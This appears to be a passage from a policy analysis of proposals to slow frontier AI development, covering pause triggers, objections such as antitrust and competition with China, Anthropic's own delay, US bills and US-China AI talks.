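A trigger based on speed would be hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic, where the plausible range for the speed-up extended well above and below a doubling. If a treaty took effect at a doubling, one side could cite the top of that range to argue that it had been reached, and the other could cite the bottom to argue that it hadn't. A capability test would give a clearer answer, but developers can train for a known test or withhold a model from it. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are harder to dispute, but a trigger based on them would take effect only after harm had occurred.

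A pause could end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date tells each side what it has agreed to, but the pause may expire before researchers have solved the problem that justified it. A condition, such as a proven method for detecting deception, would keep the pause in place as long as the danger lasts, but the party furthest behind would have a reason to keep insisting that the method was not good enough.

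An adjudicator has to settle both disputes, and needs access to secrets that neither side wants to share. A regulator or a court could do this within one country, but no such body exists for AI between the United States and China. Anthropic is delaying its next model without an adjudicator, so it set the trigger itself, judges its own progress, and will decide when to end the delay. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January.

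### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

#### It would protect the companies already in front

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that expensive rules would crush small competitors and leave Anthropic and a few others in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race is dangerous but observes that Anthropic is currently winning it, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

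If every company waits the same 60 days, a company that was three months ahead is still three months ahead afterwards. Amodei presents this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. But his proposed rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a weaker model could keep working during the wait and catch up a little. Small companies would be at greater risk if lawmakers extended costly audits to everyone.

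Amodei and Karpf are closer on self-policing than Karpf's title suggests. The September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. In November Amodei added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants government bodies, or auditors they license, to test models, and officials to be able to block training as well as release.

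#### China would catch up

Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. IFP estimates it at about eight months. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day wait would use up roughly half of an eight-month lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it.

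If American developers slowed down, some Chinese developers might slow too, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones and would have less to copy. Export controls could also hold Chinese developers back. These effects might extend the time the American lead provides by months, but Amodei's target seems to need China's cooperation.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches the same conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than any American lead. The project therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, the United States would resume research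 as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If a few months of extra care are enough to make the risk very small, the United States can take that time on its own, but a domestic waiting period changes little if alignment takes a decade. Amodei asserts that careful developers can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz complains that he never explains why he believes this or how he would notice if it were false.

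#### It might be illegal

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly looks similar. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay soon after it appeared. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

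Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

The legal risk arises mainly when companies agree on limits among themselves, which is the middle step of Amodei's plan. A company that delays its own model without consulting anyone has made no agreement, and a law that imposes a waiting period on every developer doesn't require one. Avoiding this risk is a further reason to prefer legislation, which would also bind a company that refused to join.

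#### The president opposes it

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House safety pledge that companies signed that month is voluntary. States can still act, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. State laws would apply to the largest developers, several of which are headquartered in California, but no state can negotiate with China.

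### Anthropic's pace and Anthropic's argument

In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Amodei had urged the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up. Amodei admits part of the difficulty in the November essay. His strategy is to get other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. This works best if Anthropic leads, but by leading it speeds up the whole field.

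The delay to the next model is small compared with the speed-up. If Anthropic had stopped all research for the six weeks and worked at twice its former pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still have made 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace, or about 1.8 times what it used to make in a year. It would have to halt research for half the year to return to the old rate. Anthropic did not stop all research, so the real effect is even smaller.

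Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so by that measure it is a real commercial sacrifice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and began to restrict its most sensitive models to specially protected computers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei says the delays have been costly.

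*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, gives reasons to discount the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training run start, and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

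METR's embedded staff could in principle confirm both the delay and the 14-day wait, which would answer much of this criticism. The more basic problem is that Anthropic has never published a target for its overall pace. It has named things it will do later or more carefully, but its progress could keep accelerating even if it does all of them. A target such as returning to the pace of early 2025 would let METR measure whether the company had slowed down.

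### The bills in Congress and the talks with China

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of 4 December, would give the US government some of these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

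| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when models harm third parties through unintended actions, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

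Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed. The MONITOR Act is distinctive in requiring approval before release, but that comes too late to slow the feedback loop, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research for months before asking to sell it. The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan introduced it in July, covered internal use. Developers would have had to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

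Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The draft has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill from June, comes closest to the early warning the agenda asks for. According to IFP, the bill would require reports on internal models that had shown, without being prompted, that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

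Beijing's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. But after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel partly answers the agenda's question about a Cold War-style hotline.

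Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

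Neither guardrails without details nor human control of weapons would limit how quickly a laboratory may automate its research. IFP recommends that the two governments use their new dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to check that both sides follow them.
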